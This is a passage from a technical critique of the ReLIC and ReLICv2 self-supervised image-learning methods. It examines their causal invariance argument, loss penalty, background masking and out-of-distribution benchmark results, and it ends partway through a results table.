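The independence assumption doesn't fit the Swiss and Egyptian photographs, where animal and ground were correlated because both depended on the country, the confounder in Ilse and colleagues' graph. The equation above doesn't need the assumption, because an intervention on S cuts any link between style and a confounder, and p(Y | C) is the same whether or not C and S were correlated before. But ReLIC's graph omits the most troublesome kind of feature, a style feature that correlates with content in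 the training data and that no augmentation changes.

Real interventions on S are impossible with photographs somebody has already taken. Mitrovic and colleagues therefore count each augmentation $a_i$ as an intervention that sets the style to some value $s_{a_i}$. The condition they impose on the representation is

$$p^{do(a_i)}(Y^R \mid f(X)) = p^{do(a_j)}(Y^R \mid f(X)) \qquad \text{for all augmentations } a_i, a_j$$

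where $Y^R$ is an artificial label that replaces the unknown labels $Y_t$.

Some augmentations fit this description better than others. Converting a photograph to greyscale sets its colour saturation to zero, whatever the saturation was before, which is what do(S = s) means. Brightening a photograph only shifts its existing brightness, so a picture of a dark barn remains darker than a picture of a snowfield. That is closer to the soft interventions of Akbar and colleagues. The difference matters little when comparing two views of one photograph, but shifting a style rather than setting it limits the range of styles training can produce from each photograph.

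### One class per image

As in SimCLR, image number i gets the artificial label i. It is not obvious why learning these labels would help a model tell cows from camels. To justify using them, Mitrovic and colleagues borrow the concept of a refinement from work on causal features by Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014).

A classification task divides images into groups. One task refines another if each of its groups lies entirely inside one group of the other. Sorting images of cats and dogs by breed refines the task of telling cats from dogs, because every breed belongs to one of the two species. Sorting the same images into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't, since each of those groups contains both cats and dogs. The finest task gives every image its own group, and it refines every other task on the same images. Someone who trains a model on it doesn't need to know the later tasks in advance.

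Their Theorem 1 states that if f(X) is an invariant representation for a refinement $Y^R$, it is also one for every task that $Y^R$ refines. In symbols, if $p^{do(s)}(Y^R \mid f(X))$ is the same for every style s, then so is $p^{do(s)}(Y_t \mid f(X))$.

When the fine label fixes the coarse one, the reason is simple addition. The probability of a coarse class is the sum of the probabilities of the fine classes inside it:

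$$p^{do(s)}(Y_t = y \mid f(X)) = \sum_{r \text{ inside } y} p^{do(s)}(Y^R = r \mid f(X))$$

If no term on the right depends on the style s, the sum can't depend on it either. Suppose a representation gives a picture a probability of 0.5 for Siamese, 0.2 for Persian, 0.2 for beagle and 0.1 for poodle. The probability of "cat" is then 0.7, and it stays at 0.7 under any lighting that doesn't change the four breed probabilities.

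The implication doesn't hold in reverse. If a change of lighting swapped the probabilities of Siamese and Persian, the breed predictions would change, but "cat" would still have a probability of 0.7. Invariance at the level of single images is thus sufficient for the later task but stricter than necessary. Mitrovic and colleagues expect coarser refinements to need less data, and they suggest grouping images by metadata where it exists. For instance, if an archive records which photographs show the same animal, those photographs could share one label. In their experiments, though, every image is its own class.

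### The loss, step by step

To predict which image a view came from, ReLIC compares the view with views of other images. Let $a_{lk} = (a_l, a_k)$ be a pair of augmentations. The method applies $a_l$ to the image in question and $a_k$ to the candidates, then turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p^{do(a_{lk})}(Y^R = j \mid f(x_i)) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl(\phi(f(x_i^{a_l}),\, h(x_j^{a_k}))/\tau\bigr)$$

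Here f is the encoder and τ is the temperature. The network h encodes the candidates and is either f itself or a target network, which is a slowly updated copy of f like the one in BYOL. Both representations pass through the critic g, a small fully connected network that serves the same purpose as SimCLR's projection head, and the similarity φ is the inner product of the two outputs.

Mitrovic and colleagues first state the problem with a hard limit: minimise the loss on the artificial task while keeping the difference between predictions under two augmentation pairs below a threshold ρ. For training they replace the limit with a penalty:

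$$\min\; -\sum_{i}\sum_{a_{lk}} \log p^{do(a_{lk})}(Y^R = i \mid f(x_i)) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{a_{lk},\,a_{qt}} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{do(a_{lk})},\, p^{do(a_{qt})}\bigr)$$

The left-hand part is the contrastive loss. The right-hand part is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_j p_j \log(p_j/q_j)$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constant α weights this penalty, but neither the paper nor its appendices give the value used.

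A follow-up by an overlapping team introduces a successor called ReLICv2 and spells out the original algorithm in more detail. According to Tomasev, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Self-Supervised ResNets*, one training step with a target network goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of images and make two randomly augmented views of each.
2. Pass both views through the encoder and critic, and also through the slowly moving copies of the two.
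3. For each image, compare the trained network's output for view 1 with the copy's output for view 2 of the same image and of a few other images. A softmax turns these similarities into a prediction.
4. Swap the roles of the two views to get another prediction.
5. Add the contrastive losses of both predictions and α times the divergence between them.
6. Update the trained network by gradient descent, then move the copy's weights slightly towards the new ones.

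The two augmentation pairs in the divergence therefore contain the same two augmentations in opposite order. Tomasev and colleagues also block the gradient through part of the divergence, because training can otherwise settle on degenerate solutions.

Unlike SimCLR, which uses the whole batch, ReLIC uses only a few other images as negatives. In a batch of 4,096 photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about four others belong to the same class as any given photograph, and SimCLR pushes all eight of their views away from it. If ReLIC draws ten negatives at random, the chance that at least one comes from the same class is about 1%.

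An example with three images shows what the penalty adds: a cow on a pasture, a horse on a pasture and a cow on a beach. The view to identify comes from the cow on the pasture, and the temperature is 1. One pair of augmentations keeps the views in colour and gives similarity scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three images, in that order. The other pair turns the views grey and gives scores of 2, 0 and 1.

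| | Cow on pasture (correct) | Horse on pasture | Cow on beach | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with colour | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Probabilities with colour | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.408 |
| Scores in grey | 2 | 0 | 1 | |
| Probabilities in grey | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.408 |

The contrastive loss is −log 0.665 = 0.408 in both cases, because it depends only on the probability of the correct image. The divergence also depends on how the remaining probability divides between the other two images. The logarithm of 0.245/0.090 is 1, so the divergence is (0.245 − 0.090) × 1 = 0.155.

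If the grey scores changed to 2, 1 and 0, the contrastive loss would stay the same and the penalty would disappear. The penalty would also disappear if the colour scores changed to 2, 0 and 1 instead. It therefore requires the two predictions to agree but doesn't favour the animal over the pasture. An encoder that recognises grass by its texture could match the horse to the cow in both colour and grey and incur no penalty.

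The penalty also matters less as the artificial task gets easier. Suppose the correct image has a probability of 0.99 under both pairs, and the other two images have 0.009 and 0.001 under one pair and 0.001 and 0.009 under the other. The divergence is then only 0.018. In the limit, an encoder with zero contrastive loss would give the correct image a probability of 1 under every augmentation, so the divergence would also be zero.

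Mitrovic and colleagues say that minimising the contrastive loss alone, with α = 0, does not guarantee generalisation, and that invariance must therefore be enforced explicitly. They are right that predictions can still vary with style when the contrastive loss is moderately low, as the three images show. But this doesn't show that predictions do vary much in a well-trained SimCLR encoder, and they themselves describe the comparison of differently augmented views as an implicit invariance constraint. We need experiments to tell how much the explicit constraint adds.

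### What the guarantee takes for granted

An encoder that sent every image to the same vector would satisfy the condition of Theorem 1. Its predictions about cows would be the same under every style, but they would be useless. The theorem therefore guarantees only stability, and accuracy has to come from the contrastive loss, which keeps the images distinguishable. Mitrovic and colleagues argue that recognising single images takes strictly more information than any coarser task, so an encoder that can recognise single images has the information it needs for coarser tasks. That information may still be hard to extract with a linear classifier, which is the usual test.

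A more basic gap is that the argument covers only the training images. The finest refinement gives each training image its own label, "image number i", and a test image has no such label. Adding probabilities works for "cow" because every training image either shows a cow or doesn't. Extending stable predictions from the training images to new ones relies on the usual assumption that a network behaves similarly on similar inputs, which is less safe for out-of-distribution images because they differ from the training data by definition.

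The theorem also requires equality under all styles, but training compares only those that the augmentations produce. Mitrovic and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of augmentations can't generate every style, and favour sets that generate many diverse ones. They also note that choosing the augmentations implicitly defines which aspects of an image count as style and which as content.

By that definition, the background is mostly content. The standard augmentations crop, flip, recolour and blur. They vary colour thoroughly. In the settings that Tomasev and colleagues list, each view has a 20% chance of turning grey, so 32% of pairs contain one grey view and one coloured one, which an encoder can't match by hue. Blur and changes in brightness and contrast cover some of the variation in lighting and lenses that Mitrovic and colleagues describe. But no augmentation in the set replaces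 a pasture with a beach, and cropping seldom removes all the grass. The loss therefore rewards the encoder for keeping the background, even though the paper gives background as an example of style.

Even for styles that the augmentations reach, the loss enforces less than the theorem assumes, because it contains an average over randomly drawn pairs, while the condition must hold for every pair. If 99% of pairs have a divergence of zero and the other 1% have 0.5, the average is only 0.005, but a test environment could consist entirely of the styles in that 1%. *ArCL* (2023) addresses the same weakness in ordinary contrastive learning. Its method draws several augmentations of each image and uses the two views whose representations are furthest apart, which approximates the worst case over all augmentations instead of averaging over pairs. The change works with SimCLR and several similar methods,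 because it affects only how training selects the matching views. It still can't cover a style that no augmentation produces.

Finally, ReLIC applies its penalty to predictions computed with the critic g, but linear evaluation discards g and trains a classifier on f(x). If g ignores hue, the predictions will agree across colours even when f(x) still contains hue information that the classifier can use. Tomasev and colleagues cite reconstructions by Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) as evidence that contrastive representations retain more of the background and style than supervised ones. They see such features as one reason self-supervised encoders had lagged behind supervised ones.

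### Corrupted and redrawn images

For the image experiments, Mitrovic and colleagues trained ReLIC on ImageNet and tested it by linear evaluation, training the classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs. All the methods used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers. A target network improves results by itself, so it is fair to compare ReLIC with SimCLR when ReLIC has no target network, and with BYOL when it has one.

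| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C, mean corruption error | ImageNet-C, relative error | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 69.3% | 87.5 | 111.9 | 81.7% |
| ReLIC | 70.3% | 76.4 | 87.7 | 77.4% |
| BYOL (target network) | 74.3% | 72.3 | 90.0 | 77.0% |
| ReLIC (target network) | 74.8% | 70.8 | 88.4 | 76.2% |
| Supervised | not in this comparison | 76.7 | 105.0 | 63.9% |

The conference paper and the earlier preprint report the same out-of-distribution figures. The text makes two small mistakes in describing them. It says ReLIC has the lowest error on 14 of the 15 corruptions, but the full tables show 13. It also gives the improvement over the supervised network as 4.9 points, when the difference between 76.7 and 70.8 is 5.9.

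Without a target network, ReLIC beats SimCLR by only one point on ordinary ImageNet photographs but by 11.1 points on ImageNet-C, so its advantage on corrupted images isn't just a by-product of better overall accuracy. The relative error supports this. It is the rise in a network's error from clean to corrupted images, again as a percentage of AlexNet's rise. ReLIC's error rises less than AlexNet's, while SimCLR's rises more.

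Adding the target network to ReLIC, by contrast, lowers the mean corruption error from 76.4 to 70.8 but slightly raises the relative error, from 87.7 to 88.4. Evidently, the target network makes the classifier more accurate on clean images, but the classifier still loses about as much accuracy as before when the images are corrupted.

ReLIC also does well on noise, which is not among its training augmentations. On Gaussian noise its error is 67.8 without a target network, compared with 79.4 for SimCLR and 80.0 for the supervised network. Training with blur may help indirectly, because an encoder that has learned to match blurred views to sharp ones may depend less on the fine detail that noise destroys. But SimCLR also trains with blur, so blur alone wouldn't explain the gap between the two methods.

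The ImageNet-C scores come from a system tuned with some knowledge of the shift. The linear classifier trained only on uncorrupted photographs, but according to the appendix of the preprint, *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020), its settings were those that did best on the corruptions ImageNet-C reserves for validation. These differ from the 15 test corruptions but are similar in kind. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that access to the test distribution when choosing settings can change a comparison between methods considerably. The effect is probably smaller here, since the choice concerned only the linear classifier and not the encoder.

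On ImageNet-R, ReLIC beats SimCLR by 4.3 points, but every self-supervised method does badly, and the best misclassifies 76.2% of the images. The supervised network's error is more than 12 points lower in this table. However, Tomasev and colleagues later report a supervised error of 76.0% on the same test set, which would leave almost no gap.

Neither test set puts familiar objects on unfamiliar backgrounds in a controlled way. A network that relied on grass to recognise cows could still do reasonably well on blurred photographs of cows in pastures.

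### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

The ReLIC paper and its appendices don't compare ReLIC on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R with an encoder trained the same way but with α = 0. That comparison would separate the penalty's effect from that of the transformed images, as Wang and colleagues did for supervised learning on PACS. For ReLIC, the evidence comes from comparisons with other methods, which differ from it in more than the penalty.

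SimCLR and ReLIC differ in at least three other ways. Unlike SimCLR, ReLIC augments images with solarization, which drastically distorts their brightness. Its critic has four layers, a design that Mitrovic and colleagues tuned. It uses only a few negatives, while SimCLR uses thousands. Any of these differences could affect how an encoder copes with corrupted images, and solarization is especially likely to because it makes training images look much stranger.

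SwAV, which groups images into clusters during training, scores 70.1% on ImageNet with SimCLR's augmentations and 75.3% with stronger ones. Mitrovic and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison between training objectives requires the same architecture and augmentations. By that standard, ReLIC's 11.1-point lead over SimCLR on ImageNet-C can't all be credited to its penalty.

The comparison with BYOL is closer to meeting the standard, since both methods have a target network and BYOL's augmentations include solarization. ReLIC's lead shrinks to 1.5 points on ImageNet-C and 0.8 on ImageNet-R. A lead of 0.8 points on 30,000 images is 240 more correct answers, which is too many to attribute to the choice of test images, but it could still be due to chance in training. The paper's tables give one number per method and no spread over repeated runs, so they don't show how much two ReLIC encoders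 trained from different random weights would differ.

Tomasev and colleagues later compared the two methods on more test sets. ReLIC leads BYOL on all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, by 1.7 points of accuracy on average and by 4.7 on impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Its lead is 1.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 0.8 on ObjectNet, and 0.9 on the main variant of ImageNetV2, where the shift is small. This consistency suggests that ReLIC's encoder is slightly better. But outside ImageNet-C, the lead is about one point however much the test images differ from the training images. If the penalty had mainly taught the encoder to ignore style, we would expect it to help more where the style changes most. The sketch results come closest to that pattern, because a gain from 8.0% to 9.1% is proportionally large, though both encoders still fail on more than 90% of sketches.

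BYOL's loss is the squared distance between the outputs for two views of the same image. Mitrovic and colleagues point out that this resembles a form of ReLIC's invariance penalty, so BYOL is not a version of ReLIC without that penalty either. On this reading, BYOL has an invariance term but no contrastive term, SimCLR has a contrastive term but no explicit invariance term, and ReLIC has both.

The table is therefore compatible with two explanations. Invariance may be very valuable, with SimCLR doing badly because it lacks invariance and BYOL nearly matching ReLIC because it already has most of it. Or the explicit penalty may contribute little, and SimCLR's poor results may come from its simpler augmentations, smaller projection head and lack of a target network. Without an α = 0 run, we can't tell which explanation is right, or whether the penalty accounts for ReLIC's lead over either method.

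The ranking also depends on how long training lasts. After only 100 passes through ImageNet, Tomasev and colleagues measured 61.1% accuracy for ReLIC and 64.5% for SimCLR on ordinary photographs. After full-length training, ReLIC with its target network reaches 74.8%, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR. So either the penalty doesn't help early in training, or some other feature of ReLIC cancels its benefit at that stage.

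Mitrovic and colleagues do offer one measurement meant to show the penalty at work. For pairs of classes, they divided the squared distance between the class averages by the summed squared distances between images within a class:

$$F = \frac{\lVert \mu_k - \mu_{k'} \rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j \in C_k} \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j) \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average representation of class k, and $C_k$ is the set of its images. A high ratio means compact, well-separated classes, which are easy for a linear classifier to tell apart. ReLIC's median ratio was 162 higher than SimCLR's. The values for AMDIM, an older contrastive method, clustered around 20.

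They connect this result to theoretical work by Saunshi and colleagues (2019), who showed that contrastive learning has fundamental limits unless the images of each class already lie close together in the representation. They argue that the penalty produces this concentration, so ReLIC's guarantee needs weaker assumptions. However, the penalty can only draw a class together indirectly, because it compares views of a single photograph and never compares two different cows. It could bring two cows together if heavily altered views of them look alike, but it could also bring together a cow and a horse in similar fields in the same way. The measurement used ordinary ImageNet validation images and a SimCLR encoder with all the differences listed above, so it can't isolate the penalty's effect any better than the accuracy figures can.

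### Atari games

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Atari games. Mitrovic and colleagues added each self-supervised method to R2D2, an existing agent that learns to play these games by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by the score). They gave the agent an additional encoder trained with the self-supervised loss, and fed its output into the network that estimates the value of each possible move. The appendix of the *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* preprint lists the same settings for ReLIC and SimCLR in these runs. The difference between their results should therefore be mostly due to the penalty, at least as far as the stated settings go.

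The table covers 57 games, scored so that 0 is random play and 100 is human performance. The capped mean counts any score above 100 as 100. CURL is a contrastive method designed for reinforcement learning. "Augmentation only" means feeding augmented game images directly to the agent.

| | ReLIC | CURL | SimCLR | BYOL | Augmentation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games above human level | 51 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 34 |
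| Capped mean | 91.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 89.4 | 80.6 |
| Median | 832.5 | 819.6 | 592.8 | 483.4 | 132.2 |
| 10th percentile | 83.8 | 59.1 | 37.2 | 44.1 | 32.7 |

ReLIC exceeds human performance in two more games than the other self-supervised methods, and it has the best score of any method in 25 of the 57 games, compared with 11 for CURL. Its advantage over SimCLR is clearest in the lowest-scoring games. At the 10th percentile, ReLIC reaches 83.8% of human performance and SimCLR reaches 37.2%. CURL almost matches ReLIC at the median and beats it at the 40th percentile, by 409% to 356%.

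In this setup, augmenting the images doesn't help by itself, but adding a loss that compares the augmented images makes a large difference. Most of that gain already appears with SimCLR, which raises the number of games above human level from 34 to 49. ReLIC raises it to 51.

These results provide little evidence about new environments, because each agent plays the game it trained on. No test changes the colours or background of a game after training, so relying on irrelevant details of the screen would not lower an agent's score. The Atari experiment can show that the penalty makes a representation more useful, but not that it makes one more robust to a change of style.

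The original R2D2 agent, which has no self-supervised loss, beats human performance in 52 games, and Mitrovic and colleagues report that none of the methods outperforms it. Earlier studies had found that such losses help on Atari when the agent has very little data, but these agents had the usual, much larger amount. Mitrovic and colleagues suspect that the losses lower performance because their agent combines the outputs of its two encoders too crudely, and they left better ways of combining them to future work.

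## ReLICv2: removing backgrounds and adding views

ReLIC's augmentations never replace the background, so its encoder can still use the grass in a pasture to match two views of a cow. ReLICv2, which Tomasev and colleagues introduced in 2022, partly fixes this problem. It keeps ReLIC's contrastive loss and invariance penalty but changes the views. Some now show the object on a plain grey background, and each photograph supplies six views instead of two.

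### How the masking works

To remove a background, a program first has to find the object. Tomasev and colleagues train a saliency network, which marks the pixels that stand out in a picture, by adapting an existing method called DeepUSPS:

1. Pick 2,500 photographs at random from ImageNet's training set.
2. Run four hand-designed saliency algorithms on them. Each algorithm gives every photograph a rough mask that separates object from background.
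3. For each algorithm, train a network on its rough masks and use the network's output to refine them, in three rounds.
4. Train a final network on the refined masks, then run it on the whole training set.
5. While training the encoder, replace the photograph behind each large view with its masked version 10% of the time. A random shade of grey fills everything outside the mask. If the mask covers less than 5% of the image, use the original.
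6. Crop, flip, recolour and blur the result as usual.

No step uses labels. The published DeepUSPS code started from a network trained on labelled street scenes, and Tomasev and colleagues replaced that network with one trained using SwAV, the self-supervised clustering method.

Like conversion to greyscale, grey filling sets the style to a value that doesn't depend on what was there before, as do(S = s) requires. It also has an attractive property in theory. Let x be a cow on a pasture, x′ the same cow on a beach, and T the masking. If the mask is exact, both photographs turn into the same picture, T(x) = T(x′). An encoder f that satisfies f(x) = f(T(x)) for every image must then satisfy

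$$f(x) = f(T(x)) = f(T(x')) = f(x')$$

The reasoning behind background removal is close to the chaining argument of Wang, Yi and colleagues. This single transformation would make the encoder invariant to every possible background, even though it never adds a new one.

The real masks fall short of this in two ways. They are inexact, and a mask that cuts off a cow's horns changes the content as well as the style. ImageNet also has classes such as seashore and valley, whose labels describe the scenery, so removing the background can remove the content.

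The masking is also rare. For two large views of one photograph, the chance that exactly one has a grey background is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. In 81% of pairs neither has one, and the grass helps the encoder match them as it did in ReLIC. An encoder can do well on this mixture by recognising cows from their shape when the background is grey and from both shape and grass otherwise.

### Six views of each photograph

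The extra views come from multi-crop, a technique introduced with SwAV. ReLICv2 takes four large crops of 224 × 224 pixels and two small ones of 96 × 96, which have less than a fifth as many pixels and so cost little to process. For a view x, the loss is

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{x^+} \Bigl[-\alpha \log p(x; x^+) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x),\, p(x^+)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where x⁺ runs over the other views of the same photograph. The probability p(x; x⁺) is the usual softmax, which here compares x⁺ with views of ten other images drawn at random from the batch. The constants α and β weight the contrastive loss and the invariance penalty.

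As in ReLIC, a copy of the network whose weights change slowly provides the representations to match. The trained network processes all six views, and the copy processes only the four large ones. Each of the trained network's six outputs is compared with each of the copy's four, for a total of 24 comparisons. In the pseudo-code, four of these pair a large view with itself, so 20 compare different views. ReLIC makes two such comparisons per photograph. ReLICv2 therefore gets far more training from each pass through the data, which matters when comparing the two methods after the same number of passes.

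The small crops may work against the masks. Each covers only 5–14% of the photograph and can easily show nothing but grass. The loss falls when the encoder represents that patch of grass similarly to a crop showing the cow, so training encourages the encoder to associate grass with cows.

### What each addition contributes

After 1,000 passes through ImageNet, linear evaluation gives these accuracies on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

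| | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Two views (ReLIC) | 74.8% | 75.3% |
| Six views | 76.8% | 77.1% (ReLICv2) |

The additional views are worth about two points and the masks between 0.3 and 0.5. (One passage in the paper credits multi-crop with 2.5 points, but it starts from 74.3% for ReLIC, while the paper's own table of results has 74.8%.)

Tomasev and colleagues also tested the additions after only 100 passes. The additions raised SimCLR from 64.5% to 66.2% and ReLIC from 61.1% to 67.5%, so ReLIC went from 3.4 points behind SimCLR to 1.3 points ahead.

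The benefit may differ this much because the invariance penalty makes better use of varied views, and Tomasev and colleagues argue that the penalty is needed to exploit them fully. But ReLIC may also learn slowly, and more comparisons per photograph may speed it up. The longer runs give some support to this second explanation, since the total gain shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.3. SimCLR also differs from ReLIC in more than the penalty, and none of these comparisons removes the penalty from ReLICv2.

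Masking backgrounds also helps without the invariance penalty. BYOL, which has neither that penalty nor a contrastive loss, scored 73.1% after 300 passes through the training data without masking and 73.4% with 10% of its views masked. In the same test, masking raised ReLICv2's score from 75.2% to 75.4%.

These gains are small enough to be chance. In another ablation, Tomasev and colleagues varied the number of negatives from 1 to 4,096 in ten steps. Accuracy moved between 75.1% and 75.5% without any trend, so a difference of 0.2 points after 300 passes is no larger than the apparent noise. Ten negatives and the whole batch gave nearly the same accuracy, 75.4% and 75.2%. This weakens one possible explanation for ReLIC's lead over SimCLR, that ReLIC uses few negatives and so seldom pushes two images of cows apart. Replacing the moving copy with the current network had a larger effect, lowering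 accuracy by two points compared with the best setting.

The quality of the masks has a clearer effect. In these runs, again after 300 passes, the program masked 10% of the large views and varied what it left visible:

| Visible part of a masked view | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph (no masking) | 75.2% |
| Object found by the saliency network | 75.4% |
| Box around that object | 74.5% |
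| Central rectangle covering half the image | 74.3% |
| Randomly placed rectangle covering half the image | 74.0% |
| Random points covering half the image | 73.3% |
| Object with a rectangle as large as the mask cut from the image's centre | 72.6% |

Bad masks lower accuracy by much more than good masks raise it. Removing the middle of the image, where ImageNet's objects usually are, lowered accuracy by 2.6 points even though it affected only a tenth of the large views. This fits the causal account, in which a transformation must not change the content.

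The box did worse than no masking at all. This is harder to explain, because the box removes much of the background and leaves the whole detected object visible, so it should capture some of the benefit of masking. Perhaps the small gain from accurate masks comes more from showing the encoder the object's outline than from hiding the background, but each setting was run only once, so the evidence for either explanation is weak.

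Tomasev and colleagues tried masking the backgrounds of the large views at frequencies from 0 to 100%. Accuracy was highest at 10% and fell to 73.7% when all the large views were masked. But they measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where cows mostly stand on grass and a classifier benefits from using the grass as a cue. Choosing the frequency by that measure favours infrequent masking. Accuracy on familiar data can fall both when an augmentation destroys content and when it removes a shortcut, so a drop alone doesn't show which happened. An encoder trained with 50% or 100% masking might do better on a cow at the beach, but these ablations don't include such a test.

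There is also indirect evidence that the encoder still represents backgrounds well. SUN397 is a dataset of scenes, labeled by the kind of place each photograph shows. A linear classifier on ReLICv2's representations reaches 66.2% accuracy on it, compared with 62.2% for BYOL and 61.9% for a supervised encoder. If masking had removed the scenery from the representation, accuracy on SUN397 should have suffered. ReLICv2 beats BYOL on most other datasets too, so its lead on scenes may only reflect a better encoder overall, but a linear classifier can evidently still use background information in the representation.

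### Results on the out-of-distribution tests

The OOD tests again use linear evaluation, with a ResNet-50 as the encoder for every method. The numbers are accuracies, including those for ImageNet-C, so higher is better throughout:

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.5% | 65.1% | 40.9% | 24.0% | 6.1% | 26.6% |
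| SimCLR | 69.3% | 53.2% | 31.1% | 18.3% | 3.9% | 14.6% |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 62.2% | 42.8% | 23.0% | 8.0% | 23.0% |
| ReLIC | 74.8% | 63.1% | 44.5% | 23.8% | 9.1% | 23.8% |
| ReLICv2 | 77.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% | 23.9% | 9.9% | 25.9% |

ReLICv2 has the best score of the four self-supervised methods on every test set. The paper's abstract says that it outperforms earlier self-supervised methods "by a wide margin". That phrase refers to ordinary ImageNet accuracy, where ReLICv2 scores 1.5 points above the 75.6% reached by the best earlier methods in the paper's comparison. It would not fit the OOD results. On ImageNet-R, for example, ReLICv2 beats ReLIC by 0.1 points, or about 30 more correct answers on 30,000 images.

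ObjectNet is the most relevant test of the masks, because its makers deliberately varied the backgrounds. ReLICv2 scores 2.1 points higher on it than ReLIC, which is a real improvement on a test of 18,574 photographs and the largest gain on the three sets meant to test OOD generalisation. But ReLICv2 also gains 2.3 points on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, where the photographs differ little from the training data. If the masks had made the encoder much less dependent on backgrounds, the gain on ObjectNet should be clearly larger than these, but it is slightly smaller. ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, which masking doesn't simulate, so a modest benefit could go undetected.

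ImageNet-C tells a mixed story. Although ReLICv2 is 2.3 points more accurate than ReLIC on clean photographs, it is only 0.3 points more accurate on corrupted ones, so corruption now costs it slightly more. The average hides larger movements in both directions:

| Corruption | ReLIC | ReLICv2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 36.6% | 31.1% | −5.5 |
| Glass blur | 24.5% | 22.6% | −1.9 |
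| Gaussian noise | 43.4% | 41.6% | −1.8 |
| Fog | 61.4% | 64.5% | +3.1 |
| Snow | 36.6% | 40.1% | +3.5 |
| Zoom blur | 30.5% | 34.5% | +4.0 |

ReLICv2 does better than ReLIC on nine of the fifteen corruptions and worse on six, including all three kinds of noise. ReLIC's largest advantage over BYOL was on impulse noise, where ReLICv2 falls 0.8 points below BYOL. Both versions of ReLIC include the invariance penalty, so the penalty alone can't have produced that advantage.

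How ReLICv2 compares with the supervised network depends on the kind of shift. ReLICv2 is ahead by 3.9 points on corrupted images and 3.8 on sketches, slightly ahead on ImageNetV2, and slightly behind on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Tomasev and colleagues describe it as on a par with supervised learning in OOD generalisation. They call the underlying comparison like-for-like because the architecture is the same, but the supervised network was trained with only the basic augmentations, without masks or multi-crop. The comparison therefore combines the effects of learning without labels and of using better views.

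### Two baselines for ImageNet-R

Whether ReLICv2 matches supervised learning on ImageNet-R depends on which paper's supervised baseline is right. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* reports that a supervised ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of the images, an accuracy of 36.1%. Tomasev and colleagues report an accuracy of 24.0%. The two papers report identical results for SimCLR, BYOL and ReLIC. Against the older baseline, ReLICv2 would trail supervised learning by 12.2 points instead of 0.1.

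ImageNet-R results may differ in how they were scored, which is worth checking. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, but ImageNet-R contains only 200 of them, so a tester can let the classifier choose from all 1,000 or only from those 200. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, restricts predictions to the 200.

Restricting a model's choice to the 200 classes in the test set can raise its accuracy but cannot lower it. If the right class has the highest score among all 1,000, it also has the highest score among those 200, and the restriction removes some wrong classes that might have scored higher. The effect could be considerable, because *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced the test set, limited it to 200 classes partly to avoid near misses such as confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier, and choosing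 from all 1,000 brings many similar classes back.

Neither appendix specifies which rule was used for the supervised network or for the others. Both describe linear evaluation in the same general terms, without explaining where the supervised ImageNet-R figure comes from.

The ImageNet-C results show that the two papers used different supervised baselines. The older paper's supervised row matches the one for a standard ResNet-50 in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) on all fifteen corruptions, which suggests that it came from published results rather than a new experiment. The newer paper credits its supervised ImageNet-C results to Lim and colleagues (2019). If the older paper also took its supervised ImageNet-R figure from published results, that figure may have been scored by a different rule from the one applied to ReLIC.

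When the older paper's ImageNet-C results are converted to accuracy using the AlexNet error rates it lists, its supervised network averages about 39%, compared with 40.9% in the newer paper. The newer baseline is therefore about two points better on corrupted images but twelve points worse on renditions. An ordinary difference in quality between the two networks is unlikely to produce that pattern.

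The lower figure is not an outlier. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) appears to report 21.5% accuracy on ImageNet-R for a ResNet-50 that reaches 76.8% on ImageNet. It is still unclear why the two ReLIC papers disagree. The disagreement affects any claim that ReLICv2 has caught up with supervised learning on ImageNet-R, but not the comparison among SimCLR, BYOL and the two versions of ReLIC.

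### Pretraining on 300 million photographs

ImageNet's photographs are unusually simple, with one object, often in the centre, so Tomasev and colleagues also trained ReLICv2 on JFT-300M, which has 300 million images from more than 18,000 classes. They measured training in ImageNet-equivalent passes, each covering as many images as ImageNet contains. A thousand of these equal only about four passes through JFT-300M. They used masks from a saliency network trained on MSRA-B, a separate set of photographs, to replace the background in 15% of the large views.

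On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ReLICv2 reached 70.3% after 1,000 passes, compared with 67.0% for BYOL and 67.9% for Divide and Contrast, a method designed for large unsorted collections. The lead over Divide and Contrast narrowed with longer training, to 71.4% for ReLICv2 after 5,000 passes against 70.7% for Divide and Contrast after 4,500.

The OOD results, which the paper reports in its appendix, are worse than those of the encoder trained on ImageNet's much smaller collection:

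| Pretraining data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% | 23.9% | 9.9% | 25.9% |
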